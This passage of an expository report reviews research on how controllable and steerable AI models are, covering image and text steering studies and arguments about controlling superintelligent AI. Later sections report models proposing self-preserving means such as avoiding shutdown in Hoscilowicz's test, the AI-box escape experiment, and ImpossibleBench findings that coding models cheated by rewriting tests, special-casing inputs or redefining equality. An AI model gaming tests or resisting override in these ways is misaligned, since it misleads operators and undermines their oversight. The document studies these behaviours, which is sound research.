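An intervention could do well on one of these properties and badly on another. For example, an intervention that changes a review from hostile to glowing might not produce a lukewarm review at any strength. It would reach its target but have a poor dose response, and feedback wouldn't help. In exploratory experiments on sentiment, refusal, multiple-choice questions and a grammatical task, Zhang found that which properties the interventions had depended on the task and on the information available for choosing the direction of the change.

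The measure of side effects fills a gap in the formality experiment, which scored outputs only on formality. When the user asked Qwen3-4B for a story, it replied with a one-line complaint about the rain, and this counted as a success.

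## Whether users can get the output they want

The operator wants a report cover that shows a lighthouse with a red bicycle leaning against its door. She has tried five prompts, and each time the image model has drawn a lighthouse but no red bicycle. The model may be unable to draw this scene, or she may not have found the right prompt.

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate these two explanations. A model has a *producible set*, which contains everything it can output, and some means of steering it, such as a text box. A user's goal is a *reward function*, which scores every conceivable output by how well it would suit her. The *steering function* gives the output she ends up with when she uses the model to pursue that goal. Let *r*<sub>best</sub> be the highest score of any conceivable output, *r*<sub>prod</sub> the highest score in the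 producible set, and *r*<sub>got</sub> the score of what she gets. Then

*r*<sub>best</sub> − *r*<sub>got</sub> = (*r*<sub>best</sub> − *r*<sub>prod</sub>) + (*r*<sub>prod</sub> − *r*<sub>got</sub>).

The first bracket is the *producibility gap* and the second is the *steerability gap*. Suppose the best conceivable cover scores 10, the best one the model could draw scores 8, and the operator gets a 5. Her shortfall of 5 is a producibility gap of 2 plus a steerability gap of 3. If another model's best possible cover scored 6 and she also got a 5 from it, the gaps would be 4 and 1. Her total shortfall is the same with both models, but better steering would help her much more with the first.

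The steerability gap also depends on the user. A colleague who knew the first model well might get a 7 from it, which would reduce the gap to 1. Vafa and colleagues therefore average over users and their goals. This average shares a problem with Dennett's definition, because a model will seem more steerable if its users only want pictures it tends to draw anyway.

### Copying a picture

The two gaps are usually impossible to calculate, because the user's goal is in her head and finding the best producible picture would mean searching through everything the model can draw. Vafa and colleagues avoid both problems by giving people a goal. They have a model draw a picture, show it to a participant, and ask her to get the same model to draw it again. Other people then score how close she comes. Since the model has already drawn the goal picture, the producibility gap is zero and any shortfall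 is a steerability gap.

In one study, 277 participants used ten image models to try to reproduce 554 goal images, with five attempts at each image. Raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. They would have been very satisfied with only 10% and very unsatisfied with 27%. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if practice made no difference.

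The participants' descriptions often weren't the problem. In 54% of cases, judges thought the first prompt described the goal image better than it described the picture the model generated in response.

Some of the improvement over five attempts was also luck, since anyone who tries several prompts will probably find one that works better than the first. To estimate how much, Vafa and colleagues gave a language model 100 of the participants' first prompts and asked it for more detailed variations, without showing it the goal or any of the pictures. With as many attempts as the participants had, the best variations achieved 52% of the participants' improvement, and with 20 variations they achieved 87%. The instruction to add detail may have helped by itself, so the 52% may not all be luck. But the model had no feedback, which suggests that people gained fairly little from seeing what their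 prompts produced.

The task is harder than ordinary use in one way, because the participants had to match details that nobody had chosen, whereas the operator would accept many different lighthouses. But it is also easier, because the participants could see the exact image they were supposed to get, and most users have only a vague idea of what they want. It isn't clear which difference matters more, so the 60% is not a good estimate of how often people are unhappy with pictures they want for themselves.

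### The hidden seed

Most of these models also use a number called a random seed, and the same prompt gives different pictures with different seeds. The participants didn't know which seed had produced the goal image, so even the original prompt might not have reproduced it, which seems unfair to them.

Vafa and colleagues reply that ordinary users don't know the right seed either. They also repeated the study with the eight models that accept a seed from the user, and let participants choose the seed. The attempts averaged 0.674 on an automatic measure of similarity, compared with 0.672 when participants couldn't choose.

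This check doesn't fully answer the objection, because one of the models has more than four billion seeds, and participants who could choose a seed still had almost no chance of picking the right one. In a more informative experiment, Vafa and colleagues restricted that model to a single seed for both the goal and every attempt, and participants got closer to the goal. (The model also got worse at matching pictures from other models, since it could produce fewer pictures.) Not having the right seed therefore probably accounts for part of the steerability gap.

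Whether this makes the test unfair depends on what it is meant to measure. Every goal image has a prompt and seed that would produce it, but Vafa and colleagues want to know whether people can find them. A seed that nobody can find keeps users from getting the image, just as not knowing the code keeps someone from opening the safe.

### Choosing instead of describing

A picture contains more than most people can put into words, so Vafa and colleagues tried a method in which the user writes only the first prompt. The model then offers two variations of the picture, and the user picks one or keeps the current picture. This happens four times. In one version, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) determined how different the variations should be at each stage. The training replaced people with a program that always picked the variation most similar to its goal.

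Five hundred participants tested the methods on one older model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows the average gain in similarity to the goal from the first picture to the last, and how often the last picture was closer to the goal than the first.

| Method | Gain, ordinary pictures | Last closer | Gain, tile patterns | Last closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 54.7% | 0.029 | 56.2% |
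| Choosing among suggestions | 0.040 | 62.0% | 0.053 | 66.8% |
| Choosing, with trained suggestions | 0.053 | 74.2% | 0.072 | 70.7% |

Trained suggestions more than doubled the gain for both kinds of picture, although the original gain was small. Part of the advantage may come from the option to keep a picture. Someone who rewrites her prompt gets a new picture each time, which may be worse, and the comparison uses only her last one. Even so, the experiment shows that a user's control over a model can improve while the model's producible set stays the same.

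### Headlines

Vafa and colleagues also ran a smaller study with five language models, 62 participants and 118 news headlines. Each participant saw an original headline and a restyled version, and had to get a model to turn the first into the second. Participants could not use words that appeared only in the restyled version, because otherwise they could have typed the answer. Bhargava and colleagues also had to forbid typing the answer.

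Raters were very satisfied with only about 17% of the results. The last attempt was closer to the goal than the first in 47% of cases, which is no better than chance. One participant was trying to get a headline about a "critical analysis" of the actor Michael Gandolfini's "artistic evolution". The first attempt included "artistic evolution" and "a critical examination". After several more instructions, the fifth attempt added his first name but dropped both phrases.

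### Changes nobody asked for

A similarity rating shows how far an output is from the goal, but not what is wrong with it. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) measure what is wrong with the outputs of language models that rewrite texts. They use fixed formulas to score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. For reading difficulty, for example, 0 is a text for American second-graders and 1 is a text for students finishing high school. Each text and the user's goal are then points in a four-dimensional space.

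Chang and colleagues use three measures:

- *Steering error* is the distance between the goal and the rewritten text.
- *Miscalibration* is the part of that error that lies along the requested change, divided by the size of the requested change. It is 1 if the text hasn't changed at all.
- *Orthogonality* is the part of the error at right angles to the requested change, divided by the distance the text actually moved. It measures side effects, and is 0 if there are none.

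For example, suppose the operator asks to raise a text's reading difficulty from 0.3 to 0.7 and keep its formality at 0.4. The other two attributes don't change. Here are two possible results.

| Rewrite | Difficulty | Formality | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0 |

The first rewrite is exactly as difficult as she wanted but much too formal. The second has the right formality but is hardly more difficult than the original. Both have a steering error of 0.3, so you can't distinguish them by that number alone. A test that scored only reading difficulty would give the first rewrite a perfect score.

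The operator may be unable to change the difficulty of the first text without also changing its formality. If the two always rise and fall together, and each has ten levels, she can get every level of each, so separate tests would show complete control of both. Yet she can get only ten of the 100 combinations. She can't have a difficult text in an informal style, for instance. Kalman's example of two rooms on one heating dial has the same problem.

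Chang and colleagues tested models from four families on 64 texts with 32 goals each. Every goal changed three of the four attributes. The prompt described the changes in phrases such as "slightly longer" or "much more formal", with instructions not to change anything else, even if the result sounded unnatural. The largest Llama model, Llama3.3-70B, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing values at random. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, so the text typically moved at about 46 degrees to the requested direction. For a random direction in four dimensions, the median would be about 0.91.

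Some side effects follow a pattern. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama3.3-70B tended to make it more formal as well. Its median error was 0.404 when the prompt asked it to move both attributes in the same direction, and 0.535 when the prompt asked for opposite directions. In an example from the appendix, Chang and colleagues asked a smaller model to make a casual story more formal but easier to read. The model changed "Well this happened last night" to "The aforementioned incident transpired last night". The longer words raised the reading level by about seven school grades.

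A reader wouldn't always notice a change in a formula's score. The reading formula counts only syllables and sentence length, so a chatty text full of filler phrases can score as difficult. As a check, Chang and colleagues asked a language model which of two versions was harder to read, more formal and so on. Its answers matched the formulas in 67 to 84% of cases, depending on the attribute. Some of the measured side effects may therefore be harmless, but the story about the incident shows that others are not.

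### Whether better rewrites exist

Steering error doesn't separate Vafa and colleagues' two gaps. Chang and colleagues chose values within the range of each attribute, but this doesn't guarantee that the model can produce every combination. To check whether better rewrites were available, they had Llama3.1-8B write several versions and kept the one with the smallest error. With four versions, its median error was 0.404, lower than any tested model achieved with one. The model could therefore produce better texts than it usually did, so part of the error is a steerability gap.

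Finding them requires generating many versions. Each doubling of the number of versions reduced the median error by at most 0.031, so even 128 versions would leave it at about 0.25 or more. The user also needs a program that measures the error, because she is unlikely to want to compare 128 reports herself. More detailed prompts mostly reduced miscalibration and did little to reduce side effects.

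Chang and colleagues then retrained Llama3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, using only reading difficulty and formality. The table gives averages for requests to change one of the two.

| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 versions, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
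| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

The model in the last row had almost no side effects, but its outputs were further from their targets on average than if it had returned every text unchanged. Before training, the model returned 13.2% of the texts unchanged, which easily avoids side effects. This helps explain why its orthogonality was slightly lower before training than after training for steering error, even though the trained model was much more useful.

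Steering a model through its activations has side effects too. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) first measures how strongly each behaviour can be steered before the text deteriorates. It then steers one behaviour at a time and measures how quickly each of the others changes as the steering gets stronger. A developer could use such measurements to see, for example, whether making a model more polite would also make it more likely to agree with false claims.

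### Several meanings of "steerability"

In this report, steerability means how well a user with a particular goal can get the best output the model can produce for that goal. Other researchers use the word differently, and many of them study personas. *On the steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas* (2023) measures how accurately a steered model predicts a particular person's answers to survey questions. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) scores a model by the share of its generated statements that support the persona's stance. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024) evaluates how far prompts alone can make a model adopt different personas.

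*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) examines whether changing a model's activations successfully introduces a concept into its text. Weak steering has too little effect and strong steering overshoots, so the success rate first rises with strength and then falls. Steering was less successful with surface features such as emoji or punctuation than with more abstract concepts. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) similarly reports that steering through activations works less reliably for finely specified targets than for coarse ones. The term "steerability" is also used for robots, and *Benchmarking Behavioral Steerability in Behavior Foundation Models* (2026) says the field has no unified formulation of it.

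Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, defines steerability as how effectively engineering interventions can change a system's behaviour. He distinguishes authorised steerability, by developers and users, from unauthorised steerability, by attackers. His test concerns instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that systems with very different goals would adopt similar means, such as avoiding shutdown. He adds one of two short instructions to a prompt. One encourages the model to preserve its ability to act, and the other tells it to be transparent and accept being overridden. He measures steerability as the difference between how often the model proposes such means under the two instructions.

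These definitions differ in what the controller can vary and in what counts as success.

| Source | Inputs | What the result is compared with | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues | prompts that participants write | the best output the model can produce | whether that output is good enough |
| Chang and colleagues | prompts from a template | requested values of four attributes | whether people would find such prompts |
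| Hoscilowicz | two opposite instructions | the result of the other instruction | whether anything in between is possible, and what else changes |
| *When is Your LLM Steerable?* | changes to activations | whether the concept appears as intended | whether a prompt could do the same |

A model can therefore be steerable in one sense and not in another. Qwen3-30B Instruct proposed such means in 81.69% of its valid responses with the first instruction and 2.82% with the second. This was the largest difference in Hoscilowicz's test, and makes the model highly steerable by that standard. Chang and colleagues found severe side effects in every model they tested, including a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters that may not be the same version, so it isn't steerable by their standard.

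The two results don't conflict. An intervention can shift the output a lot without letting a user get everything in between. The intervention that could make a review hostile or glowing, for example, could not make it lukewarm. A large shift can also come with changes in other behaviours. In Hoscilowicz's test, Qwen3-30B Instruct also refused more often under the second instruction, in 19.72% of responses, up from 12.68%.

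### Does capability make a model harder to steer?

Some researchers worry that AI systems will become harder to steer as they become more capable, for instance because they will be better at resisting changes to their goals. Hoscilowicz claims, however, that a system could be far more capable than humans and still be highly steerable.

This is plausible as a claim about what is possible, but Hoscilowicz's experiment provides little evidence for it. He tested models from one family at two sizes, 4 and 30 billion parameters, on 76 written scenarios. An automatic judge classified the responses, and the only interventions were the two short instructions. The gap grew from 67.60 points at the smaller size to 78.87 at the larger in the models trained to follow instructions. It shrank from 71.83 to 69.01 points in the models trained to reason at length, and from 42.38 to 34.65 in those without either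 kind of training. Hoscilowicz also points out that the larger instruction-following model proposed instrumental means less often under the second instruction than the smaller one did, in 2.82% of responses instead of 4.23%. With so few scenarios, this is a difference of one response, and he warns against interpreting changes of a few points.

Other experiments haven't found that larger models are generally harder to steer either. Vafa and colleagues found that larger image models did slightly better than smaller ones from the same family. In Chang and colleagues' test, larger models came closer to the requested amount of change but had nearly as many side effects as smaller ones. For steering through activations, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) counts 5 of 23 concepts as steerable in a model with 160 million parameters and 9 of 23 in one with 6.9 billion. The number did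 not increase further after 2.8 billion. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports no detectable trend with size in Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters, and the effects were still significant in models of 24 to 72 billion.

These results come from models that write text or draw pictures on request, so they don't address the worry about resistance. A model might follow both of Hoscilowicz's instructions in a written scenario but still undo its operator's increase to the disk limit when running a real server.

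## Goals that cannot be met

An operator asks an image model for a triangle with four sides. It draws a square, she complains, and it draws a triangle. This failure isn't evidence about how well she can control the model, because no prompt could get a four-sided triangle from any model. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, gives this request as an example of an order that nothing could fulfil.

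There are other ways for a goal to be impossible, and some of them do reveal a lack of control.

| Kind of impossible goal | Example | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | a triangle with four sides | no state would satisfy it |
| Physically impossible | a parcel that travels faster than light | we can describe such a state, but no system could reach it |
| Outside this system's abilities | the museum robot at the top of a ladder | another robot could get there, but this one can't from any room |
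| Impossible from the present state | the robot in the Hall, when it is now in the Archive | the robot could have got there from the Gallery |
| Possible singly but not together | a server that keeps every log for a year and stays less than 80% full | the agent in charge can do either, but a year of logs would fill the disk |

When the robot is stuck in the Archive, it can't get to the Hall, but the curator's inability to send it there still counts as a lack of control over which room it is in. She also doesn't control whether the robot is at the top of the ladder, but this doesn't reduce her control over which room it is in.

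People often don't know which kind of impossible goal they have, or whether it is impossible at all. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that "impossible" can mean that someone has proved a thing impossible from stated axioms, or only that the speaker can't see a way to do it. An operator who has never got a report without invented references can claim only that they can't see a way to get one.

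### The stone

Suppose we call a system controllable if someone can use it to bring about every goal in some set *G*. If *G* contains everything anyone could ask for, no system is controllable. Removing the contradictory requests hardly helps, because *G* would still contain goals beyond what the system can do, such as heating a room with a switch that only controls a light.

If we excuse every goal that the system can't reach, *G* shrinks to the reachable set, and we require only that the controller can get the system into every state she can get it into. Every system meets that requirement. A stone in a field meets it even if the only allowed input is speech. The stone has one state and stays in it whatever anyone says, so by this standard a person who talks to it controls it perfectly. The stone even meets Sontag's basic definition of a controllable system, because it has no other state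 to reach.

The same thing happens with systems that people do want to control. If we don't count rooms the robot can't reach as goals, the curator has complete control over it in the Hall, and still does after it gets stuck in the Archive. Any goal she can no longer achieve stops counting, so losing abilities never reduces her control by this measure.

### Three ways to fix the range

One solution is to fix the range of goals in advance, as with Dennett's "normal range", so that the curator can't drop the other rooms after the robot gets stuck. This doesn't rule out the stone, because someone could claim in advance that it will stay where it is and be right every time. The range must also include at least two goals that can't both be met at the same time.

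Another fix is to base the range on what comparable systems can do. A museum robot should be able to do what museum robots generally do, so a robot that can't leave the Archive falls short and a robot that can't climb ladders doesn't. But a stone does everything that other stones do, so the result depends on what we choose to compare it with. Any fault that all the systems share also wouldn't count. If every writing assistant on the market invented references, a text without invented references would fall outside the range. And if a rival company started selling a robot that climbs ladders, the curator's robot would become less controllable, although nothing about it or its remote had changed. The comparison might help her decide which robot to buy, but it's a strange way to describe how controllable her current robot is.

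The best fix seems to be to report range and reliability separately. The range is the list of outcomes reachable from the present state, and reliability is how often the controller gets the outcome she asks for when it is on that list. We can also express the size of the range as a number of yes-or-no choices, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes.

| System | Outcomes within reach | Yes-or-no choices | Requested outcome occurs |
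|---|---|---|---|
| Stone that someone talks to | 1 | 0 | always |
| Robot in the Archive | 1 | 0 | always |
| Robot in the Hall | 4 | 2 | always |
| Die | 6 | about 2.6 | one time in six |

The stone is perfectly reliable but offers no choice, while the die has many outcomes and no reliability. An impossible goal limits a system's range but doesn't affect its reliability. Vafa and colleagues similarly use the producibility gap to separate what a model can't draw from what its users fail to get.

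To get a single number, we could use the mutual information between request and outcome, which measures how much we learn about the request from the outcome. If all requests are equally likely, it is two bits for the robot in the Hall and zero for the other three. Zero is the right score for the stone, but the die gets the same score, and someone trying to improve them would need to know that they fail for opposite reasons. The range also depends on how finely we count, since a robot with four rooms has hundreds of places to stand.

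### Setting and getting goals

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set and achieve goals. Their definition addresses both halves of the dilemma, because the goals have to be plausible and success can't be a foregone conclusion. They define a goal as a desired state of the world or a non-empty set of such states. Making a four-sided triangle is therefore not a goal, since the set of states containing one is empty. Traveling faster than light is a goal, but not a plausible one. The stone staying where it is would be a foregone conclusion.

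Their explanation of "foregone conclusion" is ambiguous. Their sunrise example suggests an outcome nobody can prevent, but they also say that a goal counts as foregone if inaction reliably achieves it. A parked car stays where it is if its owner does nothing, yet she could drive it away. Under the inaction test, she isn't in control of keeping it there, and Frankfurt's driver isn't in control of a car that coasts downhill as he wants either. It seems better to call a goal foregone only if it would come about whatever the person did.

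Chin and colleagues call whoever sets the goals the *entity*, and whatever the entity uses to achieve them the *system*. (Their "system" is the means of control, such as a thermostat and its furnace, and not the thing under control.) They then describe control as a function of a goal and a system:

*f*: {all goals} × {all systems} → {yes, no}.

The value *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes" if *g* is a plausible goal and *s* has a high chance of achieving it, even if *s* fails this time. An entity is in control if it only chooses pairs (*g*, *s*) for which the value is "yes". It is in control *of a particular goal g* if it has available some system *s* for which *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes". An entity can be in control of one goal but not another, even when one is part of the other. For example, a delivery company can reliably get its parcels delivered without controlling how each driver takes them out of the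 truck.

Someone who sets an impossible goal is never in control of that goal. Whether she is in control more generally depends on whether she keeps setting such goals. If the curator keeps ordering the robot out of the Archive, her choice of goal is partly at fault by this definition.

Taken literally, though, the condition on *f* is too easy to meet. A patient in a coma sets no goals, so he never chooses a pair for which the answer is "no", and he counts as in control. Chin and colleagues say such a patient has lost control, so they must be relying on the phrase "ability to set" in the definition, a requirement that *f* leaves out.

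Chin and colleagues count changing one's goals as part of control, but they arrange goals in levels, and a change at a lower level is supposed to protect a goal higher up. In their example, a tourist meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport. He can keep most of his holiday by booking a later flight, but he loses all of it if he insists on the original plan. By this standard, the curator can't regain control just by giving up on the Hall. She is still in control if she wanted the robot there to greet visitors and can send a guide instead, but not if she merely stops caring about visitors.

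### How control is lost

Chin and colleagues get their account of losing control by turning each of their four conditions for having it into a way to fail.

An entity may become unable to set or change goals, like a patient in a coma or a parliament in deadlock. Pursuing unreachable goals can also cause this kind of failure. A man who applies only for jobs he is wholly unqualified for may stay unemployed until he is destitute, and then he cannot meet even modest goals.

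A goal can also go unmet because the loop of sensing, deciding and intervening breaks at some point. On Air France Flight 447, ice crystals temporarily blocked the airspeed sensors. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her but didn't correctly classify her or predict her path. The racing driver Ayrton Senna could see the corner where he crashed and knew how to take it, but his steering column had fractured.

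The system may also lack what cyberneticists call *requisite variety*, the capacity to counteract whatever the environment does. A heater may be too weak for a blizzard, or its owner may have capped its power to save fuel, leaving some of its capacity unused. Finally, the parts of a system may pursue conflicting goals. Chin and colleagues describe one manager who fires staff to cut costs while another hires to raise output.

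Conflicts of this kind are hard to remove completely, because tighter alignment usually reduces variety. For example, if a company prescribes every turn its drivers take, they will obey but won't be able to get around a closed road.

The heater in the blizzard counts as lost control in this account, but one could argue that it shouldn't. Keeping the house at 20°C with a weak heater was a plausible goal in October, when the owner set the dial. It is not plausible in the blizzard, and if we judge it then, the goal no longer counts and she has lost no control. Her control over the house therefore depends on when we judge the goal's plausibility and whom we ask.

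### Who decides what is plausible

Chin and colleagues reasonably leave the definition of "plausible" to the people who set the goals and to the context, because what is plausible changes. Sending a person to the Moon, for example, did not become a plausible goal until the middle of the twentieth century. In politics or business, what someone can plausibly aim for also depends on who they are and what resources they have.

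The person who sets a goal is often the wrong judge of whether it is plausible. If she is too optimistic, she will count hopeless goals as plausible and then blame the system. If she wants to look in control, she can call every goal she misses implausible. A company that sells a writing assistant might say that nobody can plausibly expect a text without invented references, while its customers point out that careful human authors produce such texts all the time. Chin and colleagues also apply the word "plausible" generously. They suggest that Google DeepMind can be said to be in control because it is making progress towards artificial general intelligence, though they acknowledge that people dispute how to define that goal.

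It is better to let experts judge whether a goal is plausible, but they can also be wrong, and they may work for the company. We can't judge by the result either, because people can fail to meet a plausible goal or meet an implausible one by luck.

It would help to treat plausibility as a forecast, written before anyone pursues the goal by someone with no stake in the answer. The forecast would state how likely the goal is to be met with the best available means, and why. The heater's owner could then say in October that she had a 95% chance of keeping the house at 20°C through the winter. If the heater could not maintain that temperature during the blizzard, she would have lost control of a goal that was plausible when she set it, and she could not revise the forecast afterwards. Someone would still have to decide how high the forecast must be for a goal to count as plausible, but any disagreement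 would be about a number available to everyone.

### An order to disobey

Some writers think that controlling an advanced AI is itself an impossible goal. Yampolskiy argues that nobody can have complete control over an AI without giving up safety, and he begins with explicit control, the literal kind. His argument runs like this:

1. An AI under explicit control obeys every order.
2. Someone gives it the order "Disobey!"
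3. If it obeys, it is disobeying, so it is not under control.
4. If it disobeys, it has broken an order, so it is not under control.
5. Therefore, no AI is under complete explicit control.

He compares the order to disobey with the sentence "This sentence is false" and with Gödel's proof that some statements are unprovable. He distinguishes it from the order to draw a four-sided triangle, which an AI can't carry out, because following the order to disobey forces the AI to disobey.

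The argument depends on the word "every" in its first premise, which requires control to cover every order that anyone could put into words, including orders about whether to obey. The best reply is that this requirement is unreasonable. Suppose *S* is the set of responses that would count as obeying "Disobey!" Then *S* would have to contain exactly the responses that it leaves out, which is impossible if there is at least one possible response. The order therefore specifies no target, so a definition of control in terms of targets does not apply to it.

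A drone pilot's joystick has no position that means "ignore this position", and nobody thinks the pilot has less control because of that. Users of an AI that takes orders in ordinary language, however, can tell it to "ignore this order". The paradox does show that such an AI can't strictly do whatever its users tell it.

Yampolskiy also offers "disobey my orders" as a longer version. This isn't a paradox if it refers to later orders. If a passenger says it to her self-driving car and then tells the car to stop, the car can obey either order but not both. The designer can resolve the conflict with a rule that the car follows the latest order, in which case it stops.

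Nothing dangerous happens in the paradox, so it can't show that control conflicts with safety. Yampolskiy relies on other claims to show that. He argues that an AI that follows orders literally may do something dangerous, and that an AI that acts on its own better judgement leaves people without control. He treats everything in between as a trade-off that guarantees neither safety nor control. Those claims may be right, but they need separate evidence.

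### Limiting something more intelligent

Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, takes the control problem to be how people could control a superintelligent AI arbitrarily, and not only in ways that benefit them. If "arbitrarily" covered everything anyone could ask for, control would fail immediately, as it does for the light switch. His argument doesn't use this, however. It is meant to rule out even a single lasting limit. It has ten steps, but most of the work is in these:

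1. A superintelligent AI is by definition more intelligent than every human.
2. Solving the control problem means significantly limiting what such an AI can do.
3. Whoever significantly limits what such an AI can do is at least as intelligent as it is.
4. If humans solved the problem, at least one human would therefore be at least as intelligent as the AI.
5. This contradicts the first premise, so there is no possible world in which humans solve it.

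The steps follow from one another, and the first is true by definition. The argument depends on the third, which looks false as a general rule. Rudnick himself describes a fungus that invades an ant's muscles, makes it bite down on a leaf high in a tree, and then grows out of its body. The fungus is less intelligent than the ant but limits it severely. He replies that his premise is only about superintelligent AI and that limits may start to require intelligence above some threshold, though he admits he doesn't know why.

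He supports the premise with an analogy. Nobody can beat the program AlphaZero in a fair game of chess without being at least as good at chess, and controlling a superintelligence would be the same sort of contest, with the whole world as the board. He also cites an experiment in which Yudkowsky played an AI shut in a box and talked by text to a gatekeeper, who would get $10 for not letting him out. Yudkowsky played twice and got out both times.

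The chess analogy assumes that both players start with the same pieces, but the people who build an AI choose much of its starting position. Even AlphaZero cannot win with only a king, however badly its opponent plays. In the box experiment, a clever person persuaded two gatekeepers, which is a reason to worry about gatekeepers. Neither the analogy nor the experiment shows that a lasting limit is logically impossible. Suppose people put a superintelligent AI in a probe with no engine and no transmitter, and launch it out of the solar system. Rudnick could answer that it would find a way back. It might, but that is a prediction about engineering, and it could be false without contradiction.

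Rudnick raises two objections himself. Developers might give an AI a goal while it is still no more intelligent than they are, and it might keep that goal as it improves itself, because changing the goal would look like a mistake by its current standards. Or a superintelligent AI might agree to a limit. Rudnick answers that neither limit is "significant". A significant limit has to result from human intervention, which excludes limits such as the speed of light, and it has to last as long as the AI does. An AI could withdraw its agreement at any time, and even a cosmic ray might change its goal.

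This answer confuses a limit that lasts with one that is certain to last. The goal might change, but it might not, and one possible world in which it survives refutes a claim about all possible worlds. If certainty were required, cosmic rays would also rule out control by something far more intelligent than the AI, which Rudnick allows is possible. This leaves the more modest claim that people would probably find it very hard to constrain something much more intelligent than they are. That claim is plausible, but a definition can't settle whether it is true.

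### What to do with an impossible instruction

Yampolskiy illustrates his four types of control with a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that she probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without being asked, because it predicts that she would benefit from a workout.

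These types differ further when the instruction is impossible. Suppose the passenger is 90 miles from the airport at 11:30 and says, "Get me there by noon." The car would have to average 180 miles per hour, which it can't do.

Explicit control gives the car no guidance, because it cannot follow the instruction literally. It can refuse and say why. Under implicit control, it would probably drive as fast as is safe and arrive at about one o'clock, as an approximation. Under aligned control, it would reinterpret the instruction. If it infers that she wants to catch a plane, it might look for a later flight. Under delegated control, it might take her home because she travels too much.

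Approximation is useful when getting close to the goal still has value. Someone who asked for 500 words will usually accept 510, but a passenger who reaches the airport an hour after her plane has left may be no better off than if she had stayed at home. Reinterpreting her request, for example as a need for a later flight, can help her more, provided the car has inferred her purpose correctly. A new ticket would be no use if she were going to the airport to meet someone.

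If the car refuses immediately and explains why, she can set another goal while there is still time, which is what the tourist in traffic needs. So refusing can help her, even though it seems to give her the least. This also suggests that if the car does something other than refuse, it should tell her what it is doing. If it silently heads for the airport at a safe speed, she will believe until noon that she is going to catch her plane. The explanation should also depend on why the goal is impossible. If two goals conflict, the car should ask which one matters more. If a goal is only out of reach from the present state, the car should say whether it can get back to a state from which the goal is reachable.

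### Tests that no correct program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied what language models do when given a goal that cannot be met. They took programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short algorithmic problems, and SWE-bench, a collection of faults in real multi-file software. Each task comes with a description of what the program should do and a set of automatic tests. They had a language model alter the tests so that no program could both fit the description and pass.

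They did this in two ways. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong answer. For example, the description asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, but a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. In the "conflicting" version, the tests contradict each other, for example by requiring both 4 and 5 as the answer for the same input. For SWE-bench, they discarded any altered task whose tests could still be passed with the original correct solution or with no change to the code.

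An honest solution must fail, so Zhong and colleagues count every pass as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models rewrote the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote programs that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or that redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true. A function could even satisfy two conflicting tests by counting its calls and returning 4 the first time and 5 the second. A program can therefore pass the conflicting tests, but not while also doing what the description says, so these two goals can be met separately but not together.

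Whether a pass shows a lack of control depends on the instructions. The loosest prompt told the model to follow the description and pass all the tests. Doing both was impossible, so a model that passed the tests had followed one part of the instruction at the expense of the other. The strictest prompt told the model to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the flaw, and not shape the code to pass. The model could follow that instruction, so if it cheated anyway, it disobeyed.

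The next table shows how often two models cheated on conflicting tests.

| Tasks and instructions | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, two loosest prompts | over 85% | over 85% |
| LiveCodeBench, strictest prompt | 1% | 33% |
| SWE-bench, strict prompt | 54% | 49% |
| SWE-bench, strict prompt and a way to flag the task | 9% | 12% |

On the short problems, an operator could almost completely control what GPT-5 did with an impossible task by how she worded the prompt. Wording had much less effect on SWE-bench, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate only from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

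The last row of the table suggests one reason. In the main experiment, the models had to complete a fixed number of turns, and after each failed submission they got a message about the tests they had failed. The prompt told them to stop, but they had no way to. When Zhong and colleagues let them end the task by submitting a phrase that called for human intervention, the two OpenAI models mostly stopped cheating. The change had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so the lack of an exit can't be the whole explanation. Allowing several submissions also increased cheating slightly. Averaged over all the models, it rose from 33% to 38% on the conflicting tasks, while success on the original SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%.

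These rates describe models from 2025, and later ones may behave differently. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but it also made the models worse at the original tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped the models from rewriting them but left the other ways to cheat.

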